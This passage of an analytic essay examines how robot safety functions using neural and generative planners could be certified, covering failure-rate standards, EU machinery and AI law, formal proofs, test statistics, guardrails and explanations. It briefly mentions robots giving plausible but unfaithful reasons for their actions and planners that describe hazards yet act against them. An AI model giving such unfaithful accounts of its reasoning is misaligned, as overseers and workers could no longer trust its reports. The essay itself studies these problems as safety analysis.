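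The proof shows that the arm satisfies its specification under certain assumptions about speeds and stopping time. An assurance case is the argument that these assumptions hold at this particular bench, based on evidence such as brake tests. The certifier decides whether the whole machine meets the requirements for a certificate, many of which have nothing to do with the proof. For example, most machines need an emergency stop as a backup to their other safeguards, so a robot without one would normally fail even if its braking proof were flawless.

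### How rarely a safety function may fail

A safety function, such as braking when a hand comes close, reduces a risk that could increase if the function fails. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions by their average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) for the same purpose.

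| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

Performance level d is a common requirement for industrial robots. It limits a safety function to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 114 years of continuous operation.

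Such a low rate is hard to demonstrate by testing alone. If failures occur independently at a constant rate and none occurs in T hours of testing, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/T per hour. For a limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour, this requires three million hours without a failure, or about 340 years with one robot. A neural network that checks ten images per second for hands processes 36,000 images an hour, so to stay within the limit it could make at most one dangerous mistake in 36 billion images.

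Engineers usually calculate the rate from the known failure rates of parts such as sensors and relays. This works for random faults, such as a relay that wears out. A wrong threshold in the braking rule is a systematic fault, which every copy of the robot has from the start. According to *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024), IEC 61508 and related standards set a maximum failure probability for random faults and require other methods to avoid systematic ones.

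An error that a network has learned is also a systematic fault, and both explanations and proofs could help with such faults. A proof can rule out a certain kind of mistake in the braking rule, and an explanation can help an engineer find a mistake in the network. Neither provides a failure rate per hour for the whole safety function, since that also depends on the hardware.

### Standards for robots and for AI

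ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition has one part for the robot and one for the finished application. It incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016 that dealt with collaborative robots. One of the methods from that specification, speed and separation monitoring, works much like the toy proof. The robot has to keep at least this distance from a person:

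S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

S_h is how far the person can move before the robot has stopped. S_r is how far the robot moves while it reacts, and S_s is how far it moves while it brakes. C is the distance a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and the last two terms allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. At the bench, S_h is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 m, and S_r and S_s together are at most 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 m. The toy proof left out the other terms and added a fixed margin of 0.2 m. If the camera can be wrong by 3 cm and the arm's measured position by 1 cm, the arm should start braking at 0.74 m instead of 0.7 m.

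An inspector can check this sum and measure the stopping time without knowing anything about the hand predictor. ISO 10218 requires evidence about the design and performance of safety functions, but no explanation of why a robot made a particular movement.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), which covers AI in safety functions, sorts AI components into three classes: those for which existing safety standards are enough, those for which additional methods can fill the gaps in these standards, and those for which no known methods are sufficient. It discusses explainability as one property to consider, but as a technical report it contains no requirements. ISO and IEC have been preparing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to follow it.

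ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, is more specific about explanations. According to Fresz and colleagues, it recommends analysing the interpretability of machine-learning software to show that its decisions depend on relevant data and not on artefacts. Developers can make this analysis a pass/fail test. A similar test for the bench might check whether the hand detector responds to hands or to the colour of the workers' gloves.

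### Safety functions that learn

Robots come under the Machinery Directive of 2006, which has no specific rules for machine learning, until the Machinery Regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027. Two of the regulation's six categories for compulsory third-party assessment concern systems that use machine learning to ensure a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". One is for safety components sold separately, and the other is for systems built into a machine.

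The European Union justifies this in the recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, by citing the systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data. The legislators responded to opacity by requiring an outside assessor, but they didn't require that the assessor, or anyone else, be able to follow the model's reasoning.

It isn't clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that is trained in the laboratory and then frozen. The recitals exclude software that can't learn or evolve and only executes programmed functions. A frozen network can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its behaviour in the usual sense. Intertek (2025), a commercial testing company, argues that such a network evolved during training and that its behaviour in operation reflects this, so most machine-learning components will probably have to meet the stricter rules. This interpretation isn't official,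 and Intertek earns money from such assessments. A manufacturer would still do well to ask a notified body before assuming that "self-evolving" excludes frozen networks.

Under the broad reading, the bench's hand predictor only helps the arm avoid unnecessary stops, so it probably doesn't ensure a safety function and needs no third-party assessment on that account. The braking rule does ensure a safety function, but it is ordinary software, so it isn't in the machine-learning categories. Conventional logic units for safety functions are on a second list, and their manufacturers can assess them without a third party if they follow the relevant harmonised standards. But if a neural network measures the distance to the hand, the braking rule depends on that network, so under the same reading the network would need assessment by a notified body.

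The detector is thus the opaque model that matters most for certification. Khan and colleagues focus on generative models that predict hazards, but a manufacturer can avoid certifying such a model by keeping it out of the safety function. Anyone using explanations to support a safety case for the bench should start with the detector.

### Records, source code and reasons

For machines designed to operate with some autonomy and self-evolving behaviour, the European Union adds several requirements that bear on explanations and proofs.

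The machine must not perform actions beyond its "defined task and movement space". This requirement is close to the kind of specification used in a safety proof. A control barrier function or a reachability analysis could provide evidence that the arm stays in its movement space, and the manufacturer could submit the derivation with the other design calculations. The task limit is harder to express mathematically. VIRF and RoboGuard check something similar when they test a plan against rules.

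The machine must also allow data to be recorded on the safety-related decision-making of its software-based safety systems. The manufacturer must keep these data available for a year so that it can show an authority that the machine complies. For the braking rule, the record could contain the measured distance, the arm's speed and the command to brake. This would be a complete account of each decision, because anyone could apply the rule to the recorded numbers.

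For the hand detector, the same kind of record would contain an image and a distance. An investigator could see that the detector reported 0.9 m when the hand was 0.4 m away, but not why. The text requires a record of decision-making but doesn't mention explanations of the model, so it's unclear whether such data are enough.

An authority can also request the source code or programming logic of safety-related software if it needs them to check compliance. The law defines source code as software written in a programming language so that it is unambiguous and understandable to humans. The braking rule fits this definition well. The code that runs a neural network may be readable too, but the network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers that no one can read this way. The definition seems to assume the kind of software machines used before learned models.

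The section on ergonomics comes closest to a right to an explanation. Where relevant, such a machine must communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, "such as what it is going to do and why". This requirement covers individual decisions, but its purpose is to reduce workers' discomfort, fatigue and stress. It includes no test of whether the reason is faithful to the model. A robot might satisfy the wording by displaying a plausible reason produced by a language model, even if something else had determined its plan.

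### The AI Act after the July 2026 amendment

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has stricter transparency rules. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that users can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The systems must also keep logs. Until July 2026, these duties were also due to apply to AI safety components in machinery.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this by moving machinery to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk duties don't apply directly. The European Commission must now add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. That is also the new date for high-risk AI in products that remain directly under the Act. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment, the date is 2 December 2027.

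The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. An AI system fulfils a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that serves only convenience or better performance doesn't count, although a component still counts if its failure would endanger someone. The hand predictor would therefore most likely fall outside the definition as long as the arm brakes without it.

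EUROGIP, a French organisation that deals with occupational risks, writes in its article *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the aim is to reorganise the obligations, not remove them. How effective they are will depend on what the Commission writes. When the article appeared in August 2026, there were no harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation. Until there are, manufacturers can use the AI Act standards to show that they comply.

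Two other transparency rules in the AI Act don't create a duty to explain a robot's movements. One gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on them. It is meant for decisions such as rejecting a loan, not braking a robot arm. The other requires providers to tell people they are dealing with an AI system. It could apply to a language-model planner that talks to a worker, but it doesn't require the planner to give reasons.

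### Aviation as a contrast

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency goes further by setting explainability objectives in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. Applicants have to identify who needs explanations and for what purpose. Pilots need explanations that are clear, relevant and on time, while engineers and accident investigators need different information. The guidance is not binding law, and an objective to provide explanations is not a method for proving that they are faithful. But the agency expects applicants to plan and defend their explanations, whereas a robot manufacturer can for now leave them out of the technical file.

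| Text | Position in December 2026 | Explanation of individual decisions | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Directive | Applies until 20 January 2027 | Not required | Design |
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Reasons for planned actions, where relevant | Design and safety decisions |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Not directly applicable to machinery; equivalents due by 2 August 2028 | Output that users can interpret | Design and logs |
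| ISO 10218, ISO 13849-1 and IEC 61508 | Voluntary standards | Not required | Design |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Guidance | Not required | Not required |
| European aviation guidance | Guidance | An objective, depending on who needs it | Design and operation |

### What experts in Germany, Austria and Switzerland expected

Legal texts don't settle whether certifiers would find explanations useful. Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts about this between January and March 2024. All came from Germany, Austria or Switzerland or lived there permanently, and all had some knowledge of both certification and explanation methods. Only one had the highest rating for expertise in both. The researchers asked about the experts' experience with explanations, the place of explanations in certification and their future. Two people then coded the transcripts by theme.

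The experts mostly agreed on what explanations are good for. They had used them to find errors in models, to check whether a model's behaviour was plausible and to understand data better. Many used SHAP because it is free and easy to run, although they doubted its reliability and knew of the attack on it by Slack and colleagues. Projects failed when the intended readers couldn't understand the explanations, had no time for them or couldn't check the correlations in them.

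The experts disagreed about how much explanations would contribute to certification. One group expected them to play a minor role because performance thresholds already exist, or because explanation methods can't be robust and complete enough for complex models. The other group, which included people who had used explanations successfully, argued that certification is meant to prevent harmful defects and that explanations help to find them. Even this group saw explanations as a small piece of evidence alongside testing, formal verification and human inspection. Almost everyone thought that explainability can't be measured, or at least not without user studies.

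Fresz and colleagues therefore distinguish between using explanations for debugging and using them for certification. An explanation is useful for debugging if it sometimes leads an engineer to a fault, but one used for certification has to provide assurance about how the model works, including assurance that the explanation itself is correct.

Two of the experts raised a problem specific to certifiers. Certifiers currently check whether a manufacturer's evidence conforms to the standards and assume that the evidence is correct. But an explanation can be wrong even if everyone involved was honest. Either the manufacturer would have to guarantee that it is right, which is hardly possible with current methods, or certifiers would have to examine how it was produced. Proofs are better in this respect because a certifier can run a proof checker without trusting the manufacturer, though she would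 still have to examine the proof's assumptions herself.

Another expert pointed out that traditional testing relies on a hypothesis of uniformity, the assumption that one test case can stand for a whole class of similar cases. If the arm stops for a hand at 0.6 m, engineers expect it to stop at 0.61 m. For a neural network, it is hard to say which images are similar enough for this assumption to hold. Sufficient reasons could help, since a proof that certain input values fix the output covers every input that shares those values. The experts didn't discuss this, and it would only be practical for networks small enough to verify.

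The interviewees saw potential in formal verification of safety-relevant properties and in neuro-symbolic methods, which combine neural networks with explicit rules. They saw explanations as a potentially useful addition. Khan and colleagues' proposal combines roughly these tools, which the interviewees listed separately. Fresz and colleagues also mention Landgrebe's more radical 2022 proposal to replace explanations with "certified AI" that relies on specifications, tests and formal logic.

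The study's arguments are useful, but it is weak as a survey of opinion. Fresz and colleagues found their interviewees through their own networks, and they argue that more participants would have made no difference because the main opinions converged. But people in the same professional circles may well agree with each other more than certifiers in general do. The interviews also predate the Digital Omnibus and the spread of language models trained to reason at length.

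### An auditing framework with proofs and traces

The closest thing to a plan for putting the two halves together is a framework from Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*. They start from a complaint much like that of the two experts. Existing governance standards, they argue, check that a company has procedures for managing risk but not whether a model's decisions are correct. They call the difference an audit gap and propose that a system should have three capabilities to close it:

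- Verification means proving that the system adheres to a stated rule, even if a neural network is part of it.
- Traceability means recording the chain of reasoning that led to a decision, in a form people can understand.
- Correction means being able to fix a fault without retraining the whole model, for example by changing a rule.

The bench's braking rule has all three. The derivation of the 0.7 m threshold verifies the rule, and a log of distances and commands makes each stop traceable. If the brakes wear and the arm needs 0.3 s to stop, an engineer can correct the rule by recalculating the threshold as 0.2 + 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.95 m. The hand predictor has none of the three. VIRF partly has them. Its checker can trace a rejection to a rule, and an expert can edit that rule, but the language model's reasons for proposing the plan stay hidden.

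Guo and colleagues count a system's reasoning as traceable only if the steps are a by-product of the computation itself, which rules out LIME and SHAP. This is a sensible requirement for a system presented as showing its reasons. But they go too far, at least for robots, when they call approximate explanations "legally insufficient" in high-stakes settings. The Machinery Regulation sets no accuracy requirement for a robot's stated reasons, and the manufacturer of an ordinary safety function needs no explanation of a model.

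The review also describes neuro-symbolic systems as a structural necessity for auditing, but its selection of studies can't establish this. It kept 150 of 191 distinct records and included only studies that combined neural and symbolic components and addressed at least one of the three capabilities. These studies can show how neuro-symbolic systems support auditing, but not that other systems can't. A black-box planner behind a conventional, well-tested emergency brake may be easier to audit than a neuro-symbolic planner with a hundred rules of uncertain quality.

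The framework would still be a useful checklist for a manufacturer. But because it treats proof and trace as separate capabilities, a robot could meet both requirements even if its proof and trace concern different components.

### Where an explanation fits in an assurance case

An assurance case makes this easier to see, because each piece of evidence has to support a particular claim. Here is a simplified one for the bench:

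| Claim | Main evidence | What an explanation could add |
|---|---|---|
| Braking at 0.7 m keeps the arm 0.2 m from the hand or still | Proof | A readable list of the assumptions |
| The arm stops within 0.2 s | Brake tests | Nothing |
| Hands at this bench move no faster than 2 m/s | Measurements of workers | Nothing |
| The detector measures the distance to the hand correctly | Tests with images from the bench | Signs that it relies on gloves or lighting |
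| Workers understand why the arm slows down | User trials | The message that the trials test |

Explanations are most valuable for the detector, which has no proof and can't be tested on every image. They work best there as evidence against the claim. If a test confirms that the detector relies on gloves, the engineers have to fix it before they can use the claim, but a heat map that looks fine adds hardly any support. This matches the role ISO 21448 gives interpretability analysis and what the more optimistic experts had in mind.

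For the braking rule, an explanation helps the inspector find the assumptions that the other rows of the table have to support.

The Machinery Regulation's list of documents doesn't prevent a manufacturer from submitting an explanation and a proof together. The technical file must contain design calculations, test results and any explanations needed to understand how the machine operates. It is unclear whether a regulator or notified body has ever accepted such a combination as evidence. Khan and colleagues cite no such case in support of their proposal. Fresz and colleagues don't report one either, but their interview questions didn't cover it. A precedent could also exist without being public, because manufacturers don't normally publish their technical files and the Machinery Regulation requires authorities and notified bodies to protect trade secrets.

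## Whether the combination makes safety reasoning certifiable

Khan and colleagues don't spell out why combining explanations with guarantees should make generative safety reasoning certifiable. Their conclusion would follow if four things were true:

1. The facts that the robot's software passes to the rules are true.
2. The rules cover the hazards.
3. The guarantee covers the generative model's reasoning, and not only the actions that a filter lets through.
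4. People who read the explanations judge the robot better than people who don't.

### Whether the facts are true

A proof can't correct a wrong measurement. For any safety rule,

P(rule broken) ≤ P(rule broken | facts true) + P(facts false).

If the model of the world is right, a valid proof makes the first term on the right zero but does not change the second. Suppose the worker at the bench reaches towards the arm 60 times an hour, and the detector misses her hand completely in one reach out of 10,000. The arm then fails to brake for her 0.006 times an hour, or about once a month if she works eight-hour shifts. That rate is 6,000 times the upper limit for performance level d.

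Even a brief miss can lead to a collision. Suppose the camera takes ten images per second and the gap between hand and arm is shrinking at the worst-case speed of 2.5 m/s. One missed image delays braking by 0.1 s, during which the gap shrinks by 0.25 m. The arm then starts to brake when the gap is 0.45 m instead of 0.7 m. Since the gap can shrink by another 0.5 m before the arm stops, the arm may hit her hand while still moving.

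Facts about what objects are and how they relate are harder to establish than a distance. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eleven multimodal language models notice hazards in simulated kitchens, such as a phone in a sink. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 52.5% of the hazards from images alone, and 92.5% when the researchers added a correct description of the scene in words. The model could evidently identify dangers but often failed to extract the relevant facts from the picture. The researchers tested Gemini on only 100 examples because of the cost, but the best open-weight model also improved, from 39.5% to 60.8%.

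Newer models interpret images more accurately, but their accuracy varies by setting. *SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to turn images into logical facts and scored the results with F1, which penalises both missed and invented facts. The model scored a perfect 1.000 on real photographs of coloured blocks. In simulated kitchens, it identified every object correctly but scored only 0.851 on facts about those objects. If it missed facts as often as it invented them, it missed about one true fact in seven.

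Azirar and colleagues conclude that current models already excel at this step. That may be fair for planning, where a search can often find a working plan despite a wrong fact. But if the missing fact is that the object in the gripper is sharp, a safety check cannot recover in the same way.

Small error rates also add up over a task. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models that answered yes-or-no questions about images for a conventional planner, which treated the answers as facts. In a simulated household, even the strongest models stayed below 90% accuracy on some kinds of fact, including whether something was open or within reach. One task can require up to 120 answers. If each answer had a 99% chance of being correct and errors were independent, the chance that all 120 were correct would be 0.99^120, or about 30%.

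This method solved 5% of the household tasks, compared with 34% for models that chose actions directly. With coloured blocks, where the models read the images more reliably, it solved 46%, compared with 9% for choosing actions directly. Most of the errors would only make a robot fail at its task. The dangerous errors occur when the model wrongly confirms that an action's conditions hold. The simulator rejected such actions, but a real arm might attempt them.

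Tests on real robots found similar problems. *SkillWrapper* (2025) reports that, in an experiment with a Franka arm, a vision-language model was right only 60% of the time on two of the six kinds of fact the robot used, and always right on the other four. *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (2025) reports that a two-armed robot sometimes mistook an apple for a tomato. An average accuracy would hide differences between kinds of fact, so an inspector would want a separate figure for each kind that a safety rule uses.

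One response is to treat the model's answers as uncertain. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) keeps a probability for each fact and looks for a plan that is likely to work. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to a bowl being ceramic and 10% to it being metal. A checker that accepts the more likely answer would let the robot microwave the bowl, but one that allows at most a 1% risk of metal would not. This only helps if the probabilities are accurate. If the bowl is metal and the model assigns 99.9% to ceramic, the stricter checker would also let the robot microwave it.

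Another response is to make the model describe the scene before it judges. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* (2026) tested hazard detection on 394 laboratory scenes. Models did worst with images alone and improved when they first wrote out the objects and their relations. A person can also check this list, although it can contain the same mistakes as the judgement.

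For the bench, the most practical solution is to make the rule depend on fewer learned facts. A laser scanner built for safety functions can establish that something is within 0.7 m without recognising it as a hand. No comparable sensor exists for "this bowl is metal" or "this tool would hurt her if she took it by that end". The premise that the facts are true is therefore defensible for simple distances, but not yet for most of the facts a planner like VIRF's needs.

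### Whether the rules cover the hazards

Even if every fact is correct, the robot can still cause harm that no rule covers. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) point out, for example, that a household robot shouldn't serve peanuts to someone with an allergy, hand an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old or leave a blanket on a heater. They consider it infeasible to list all such constraints. Some of them also depend on circumstances that no camera shows, such as whether a building has scheduled maintenance when the robot turns off the electricity.

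The choice of a formal language restricts the rules further. *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (Cohen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off in which formal representations make safety guarantees possible but limit how much of what a person says the robot can represent. For example, "Avoid the red room" has a short, exact translation into temporal logic, but "Give the worker enough room" can't be translated until somebody decides how much is enough, which may depend on whether the arm is holding a cloth or a blade.

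The objection is much weaker for the bench arm than for a household robot. A manufacturer has to define the machine's task and identify its hazards even if no one attempts a proof. If the arm only passes six kinds of part, a few engineers can examine every part and every way of holding it. They may still overlook a hazard, but that would be a flaw in the risk assessment, and it would exist with or without a proof. The list of hazards becomes less reliable as a robot's range of tasks grows.

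Rules about the meaning of an action are also a poor way to control physical contact. In *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) describe a robot that has to wipe a table without pressing on a cup. If its vision-language model mistakes the cup for part of the table, the plan passes every semantic check, because the robot is allowed to wipe the table. The error appears only when the arm pushes into the cup and the force rises. A low-level controller with a force limit can still prevent damage, because it relies on measured force rather than the mistaken label.

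Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against treating semantic safety as evidence of safe contact. They know of no published study showing that written instructions alone, such as "do not exceed 5 N", reduce the excessive forces measured on a real robot. Researchers usually judge such instructions by their effect on plans and refusals, or test them with a low-level controller that would enforce the limit anyway. An experiment could separate the effect of the instructions from that of the controller by changing only the instructions. VIRF's perfect score for hazardous plans is likewise evidence about plans rather than contact forces.

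Proofs about contact are possible but harder than proofs about distance. When an arm touches something, it can switch abruptly between moving freely, sticking and sliding, and a single barrier function may not remain valid across these changes. Small position errors that would hardly matter in free air can also produce large forces during contact. If an arm's target is 2 mm behind a surface with a stiffness of 50,000 N/m, the arm pushes with up to 50,000 × 0.002 = 100 N.

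### Proofs that rest on a model of the world

These problems are part of a wider dispute about how far proofs can make AI systems safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes that safety guarantees should have three components: a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The braking proof is a small example of this approach.

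Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, not the physical world. He argued that the threats people worry about most involve systems that are too complex to model well enough and whose starting conditions nobody could measure precisely enough.

Dickson's objection is less serious when a model only has to set limits. The bench's model of the worker is one number, the top speed of her hand. It covers every reach up to 2 m/s, including clumsy and irrational ones, without predicting where she will reach. Because the model is so crude, the arm stops more often than necessary.

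It is much harder to find a useful limit for the harms that Sinha and colleagues describe, because no limit comparable to a top speed covers the ways a meal could hurt a guest. They point out that even defining a set of states that captures both the physical situation and its meaning is extremely challenging. A developer could make the model very cautious, for example by treating every food as a possible allergen, but then the robot could never serve a meal. Dickson therefore seems closer to the truth about general-purpose robots, at least until someone produces a model that is cautious enough to trust and precise enough to use.

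### Whether the guarantee covers the reasoning

Even with true facts and complete rules, the guarantee may apply to the wrong part of the robot. Let G be a generative planner, x the situation and F a filter that corrects the planner's proposals. If the filter's assumptions hold, its theorem has this form:

for every planner G and every situation x, F(x, G(x)) is a safe action.

The theorem holds for every planner, including one that treats hands as harmless. It therefore doesn't show whether a particular planner reasons well, so it can't be used to certify that planner.

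Nobody needs to certify the reasoning where the rules keep every action safe. Beyond those rules, the robot's safety depends on the planner again. It also depends on a generative model when that model supplies the filter's facts or writes its rules, as in RoboGuard. An intervention can also do harm, as with the dropped loads in SAGE's experiments.

The robot's actions aren't a reliable guide to its reasoning either. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues tested the same models on recognising hazards and on removing them during household tasks. With correct descriptions of the scene, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 92.5% of the hazards but took the right corrective action for only 60.1%. When it had only images, it recognised half of the hazards involving spoiling food but took the right action every time.

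A planner may thus describe a danger correctly and then ignore it, or act correctly without identifying the danger. Sinha and colleagues call this mismatch reasoning-action misalignment and note that it makes failures harder to anticipate and debug. The mismatch adds to the evidence that a model's stated reasons can be unfaithful.

To certify the reasoning, a manufacturer would need to prove a claim about G itself, for example that it never rates an action as safe when a hand is in the way. Available methods can prove such claims for small networks, but not for a large language model.

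### What a clean test record can establish

A manufacturer that can't prove the planner's judgements correct might test them instead. Suppose the planner fails each task with probability p, independently of the other tasks. The chance of no failures in n tasks is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

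The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. A perfect score on ViPlan's 75 household tasks would leave a failure rate of up to 4% plausible. VIRF produced no hazardous plan in 210 tasks, which gives a limit of about 1.4%. None of the 35 manipulated requests in RoboGuard's physical robot tests succeeded, which gives a limit of about 9%.

These limits are too low because the tasks were not independent. VIRF's 210 tasks took place in 28 kitchens, and a rule that works for one task in a kitchen will probably work for similar ones. If each kitchen counted as one trial, the limit would rise to about 10%. The calculation also assumes that future tasks resemble those in the test, so it doesn't account for hazards missing from the benchmark.

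Converting a rate per task into failures per hour, the unit that safety standards use, requires more information. If the robot does 30 tasks an hour, a limit of 1.4% per task allows about 0.4 hazardous plans an hour. But a hazardous plan isn't necessarily a dangerous failure of a safety function, since the arm may brake before anyone gets hurt. Failures can also happen between tasks, such as when the robot is driving to its charger. And a robot that keeps repeating a task it always gets wrong will fail more often than its average over different tasks.

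Suppose nevertheless that every hazardous plan counts as a dangerous failure. At 30 tasks an hour, the three million failure-free hours needed for performance level d would amount to 90 million tasks. Sinha and colleagues also note that testing safety in the real world is slow, costly and unsafe. They expect safety cases for general-purpose robots to rely heavily on simulations and question-answering tests, with a limited number of real trials. An inspector would then have to judge how well the simulation matches the world, much as they would have to judge the model behind a proof.

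### The case for modular guardrails

If neither proofs nor tests can establish that the planner is safe, engineers can try to make the robot's safety independent of the planner. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guardrail with two gates between a robot's large pretrained models and its motors. A decision gate examines each plan and can reject it or ask the user a question. An action gate examines the movement commands and corrects any that would violate a physical limit. Every command must pass through the guardrail before it reaches the motors.

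They argue that different hazards require different checks. A collision filter can't detect that a particular way of handing over a knife is dangerous, and a language model that can is too slow to prevent a collision. Training the planner to behave well helps in ordinary situations, but it leaves nothing to stop the robot when the training fails. With separate modules, engineers can also test or replace one check without retraining the whole system.

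This argument persuasively supports using more than one check. Its support for this particular design is weaker, because Kim and colleagues give examples of failures but report no experiments. They also limit their claim to open-ended settings, so it doesn't show that a bench with one narrow task needs a decision gate.

They acknowledge that the guardrail doesn't make the generative model itself any safer. The decision gate may also use a large model, perhaps one trained on much the same data as the planner, so it may overlook the same hazards. Suppose the planner proposes a hazardous plan in 10% of tasks and the gate misses 10% of hazardous plans in general. A hazardous plan would get through in 1% of tasks if the gate's misses are unrelated to the planner's mistakes, but the figure could be close to 10% if the gate overlooks the same hazards as the planner.

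Sinha and colleagues add that a guardrail for a general-purpose robot may need an equally broad understanding of safety. In that case, the decision gate would be about as hard to certify as the planner. They also warn that layers that work well alone can behave dangerously together, for instance because of mismatched timing.

Kim and colleagues base their safety assurance on checks that are separate from the planner and impossible to bypass. This assurance doesn't require anyone to understand the planner. Explanations would therefore belong in a safety case only if they improved what people do.

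### Whether explanations improve people's judgement

Experiments on this question have had mixed results. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people classify reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI system. The advice improved people's performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations mainly made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Psychologists call accepting wrong advice over-reliance.

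*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five experiments with 731 participants, who tried to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI system. Over-reliance on the system depended on how much effort it took to check its answer and on what participants stood to gain. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking easy.

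People can also trust a robot too much when it explains nothing. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues staged a fire alarm, and all 26 participants followed a robot that offered to guide them out. Half of them had watched the same robot navigate badly a few minutes earlier. A fluent explanation from such a robot could easily make people trust it even more.

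The maze experiments suggest that the format of an explanation matters a great deal. A user can easily check a report like VIRF's, which names a metal pot in a microwave, by looking at the pot, but even an engineer would need further tests to check a heat map over the joints of a robot arm. The driver who became more cautious after seeing CW-Net's display is an encouraging example, but he was a trained professional. Shefin and colleagues found only a small improvement when they added risk estimates to their explanations.

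A manufacturer that wants credit for its explanations should therefore test whether they help inspectors notice when the robot is wrong. It could insert known faults into recordings of the robot, show the recordings to inspectors with and without explanations, and count how many faults each group misses. Asking the inspectors whether the explanations were helpful wouldn't show this, because people may like an explanation that misleads them.

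### Two robots with the same filter

Suppose two identical robot arms have the same planner and the same proven filter, but only one explains its actions to the worker. There is a good argument that a certifier should treat them alike, because the filter permits exactly the same movements on both arms, and a message on a screen cannot make a permitted movement safer.

The explanation could even undermine the proof. A worker who thinks she understands the arm may reach in faster than she otherwise would. If she reaches in at 3 m/s, the arm would have to start braking at 0.2 + 3.5 × 0.2 = 0.9 m, but both arms start braking only at 0.7 m.

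The argument for treating them differently starts from hazards the filter doesn't cover. Suppose both arms hand the worker a knife blade first because no rule mentions blades. If the second arm's display shows which rules it applied, an engineer can see that none concerned the direction of the blade. She could notice the same omission by watching the first arm, but only if she was there and knew what to look for.

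Explanations could also save time after an accident. An investigator needs to know whether the detector missed a hand, the rules didn't cover the situation, or the arm took longer to brake than the model predicted. Each cause needs a different fix, and a record of the facts, rules and commands would help to distinguish them. The planner's own description of its intentions would be much weaker evidence.

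But both benefits come from keeping a record, and the first arm could keep the same record without showing it to the worker. The fair solution is probably to give both filters the same certificate and assess the records separately, as part of how the manufacturer finds and corrects faults after the sale. Sinha and colleagues make a related point when they recommend continuous evaluation instead of a single assessment.

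When an action is blocked, however, the reason for the block can affect what the robot does next. For example, VIRF's planner refused fewer safe tasks when it received explanations for its rejected plans. For an arm that is safe when it stands still, fewer refusals make it more useful but hardly matter to the certifier.

Standing still isn't always safe for a robot. Kim and colleagues describe a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. If the decision gate only reports "unsafe", the robot may freeze with the pan in its gripper. If the gate instead passes on the reason, that the pan is hot and the child is approaching, the action gate can keep the robot 1.0 m from the child rather than the usual 0.3 m, slow it down and choose a more distant place for the pan. Because the explanation directly changes the robot's movement, a certifier would have to examine it as part of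 the safety function.
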